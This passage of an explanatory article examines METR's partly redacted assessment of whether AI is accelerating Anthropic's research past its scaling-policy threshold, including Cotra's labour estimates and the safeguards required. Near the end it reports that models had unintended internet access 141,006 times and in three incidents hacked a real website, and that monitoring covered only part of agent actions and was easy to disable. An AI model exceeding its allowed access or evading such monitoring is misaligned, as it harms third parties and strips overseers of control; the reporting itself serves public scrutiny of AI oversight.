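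Anthropic's threshold depends on what caused an acceleration and whether it will continue, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasoning on both. Outsiders can see the range of benchmark estimates and ask which assumptions are reasonable. They have little basis for judging whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration or 40%, and they can't check why METR expects no bottleneck.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. This commercial reason may also be a safety reason, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could speed it up everywhere. But outsiders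 can't judge whether each redaction was necessary for that purpose.

Full disclosure would let other experts test METR's reasoning, but it might not end the disagreement. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without revealing it to competitors.

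Readers therefore have to rely on METR's independence more than usual. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic's rules for official outside reviewers mention financial interests and close personal relationships, but not job offers. METR criticised Anthropic's redactions, though it acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

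Anthropic also cancelled one part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That information would have helped show whether safety research was keeping pace, though not whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

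Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argued that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in how fast people work. Each of the three steps in her calculation depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

Cotra starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from software. If software used to provide a share s of overall progress, it must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for the overall pace to double. That is three times as fast if s is a half, and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

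Next, she assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power available for experiments contribute equally to software progress. In the standard formula, the speed of progress is then proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. If AI increases only the labour, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a twofold speed-up requires four times the labour.

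This step is sensitive to how much labour matters. If the exponent on labour were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the range would be about 6 to 16 times, and at 0.6 it would be about 3 to 6 times.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Because the acceleration had already lasted several months, Cotra raised her estimate to about tenfold. She called this very uncertain and did not rule out a substantially higher or lower figure.

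Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees reported, by emoji reaction, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people have misjudged AI's effect on their speed before.

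Cotra's figure is higher than some comparable estimates. The formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt implies that researchers must become 3.5 times as productive for progress to double, and Redwood Research guessed five times. Much of the difference comes from her second and third steps. Her result also depends on the starting point. If Anthropic is progressing only 1.4 times as fast as before and software provides half of progress, software is improving 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labour gain of about 3.2, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

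Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is much more speculative than the tenfold estimate, because it requires AI's help to keep growing faster than research gets harder. Estimates of the returns to research effort are too uncertain to show whether that would happen.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

One reason for caution is that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly in the period before late 2025 that METR used for comparison, which would make its later progress look like a larger acceleration than it was. The company's policy guards against this by using its fastest sustained earlier rate as the baseline. As a hypothetical example, if its best earlier stretch was 25% faster than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, a pace of twice the average would be only 1.6 times the best.

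The comparison could also make the acceleration look too small. Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, so people had some AI help during the last months of the earlier period. Without that help, the earlier rate would have been slightly lower.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic has, which would make the 1.4 misleading. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum scores on many of the tests, so each new model's scores give less information about the rate of progress.

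Anthropic didn't believe that AI had caused the large jump in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Better training methods, a larger staff or a one-off success could have produced much of the gain without any feedback loop. Suppose an index normally rises 12 points a year, and a single human discovery adds 10 more. The index rises 22 points that year, 1.8 times the usual amount, but only 12 points the next year. If measured before that slowdown, the rise would look much like the start of self-improvement.

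Evidence from the unreleased models makes a one-off jump less likely. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend. But the points keep rising faster than before when the newer unreleased models are included. As Anthropic added recent models, the benchmark estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Even the lower figure would have surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, below the 1.4 times that METR found with all developers included. Mowshowitz was more surprised that others were surprised, because the companies had been warning for months that their research was accelerating.

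### Whether a doubling meets the definition

The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration part of its threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already met it. Companies often use such filings to warn of things that may never happen, so "may" commits Anthropic to very little. The filing still gave a stronger warning than the public had received in August.

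Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if the test is whether Anthropic has doubled its best earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause. But the policy also requires twice the pace the company would now expect without significant help from AI, and METR's central estimates don't clearly meet that requirement.

Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the earlier pace, so its actual pace is only about 1.67 times what it would be without AI. To meet the requirement of doubling the pace without AI, it would have to progress at 2.4 times its earlier pace. That is within the range METR would not find surprising, but above its central estimate.

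Under the policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. If AI's contribution is growing and no bottleneck is in sight, as METR found, the company could reasonably expect to reach the required pace soon. Whether it has already crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on how soon it must expect the doubling to happen, which the policy doesn't specify.

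Anthropic, not METR, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for the purposes of outside review. Mowshowitz expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He also expects them to find a way around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. He objects to such workarounds because a commitment matters most when the company would rather not keep it.

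### What Anthropic would have to do

Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but would not automatically stop any training. For models past the threshold, Anthropic also plans to make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than everyone in its public bug-bounty programmes combined.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay development if necessary in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That evidence may be hard to get, since OpenAI reportedly also has internal models far stronger than its public ones. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a comparable model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic would have to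 delay as needed until, as far as it could tell, its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

Some of the planned safeguards were far from complete in August. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, but its monitoring then covered only part of what its agents did. One monitor checked a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. Researchers reviewed about 50 of the most suspicious records by hand each week, and the company acknowledged that some of the monitoring was easy to disable.

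Anthropic also missed a serious failure until the OpenAI incident prompted it to review its records. During an evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents a model hacked a real website. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is not close to completing its planned measures and that they would not be enough even if it did.

By early December, Anthropic had not announced that it had crossed the threshold. It had adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for research, postponed its next main training run and promised outside evaluators more access. These steps could give people more time to check AI's work, but Anthropic's policy did not require them in response to crossing the threshold.

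Anthropic's policy requires its next risk report by mid-February 2027. In it, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic decides before then that an internal model poses a significantly greater risk from automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Otherwise, up to six months can pass between reports, which at twice the old pace is enough time for what used to be a year's progress.
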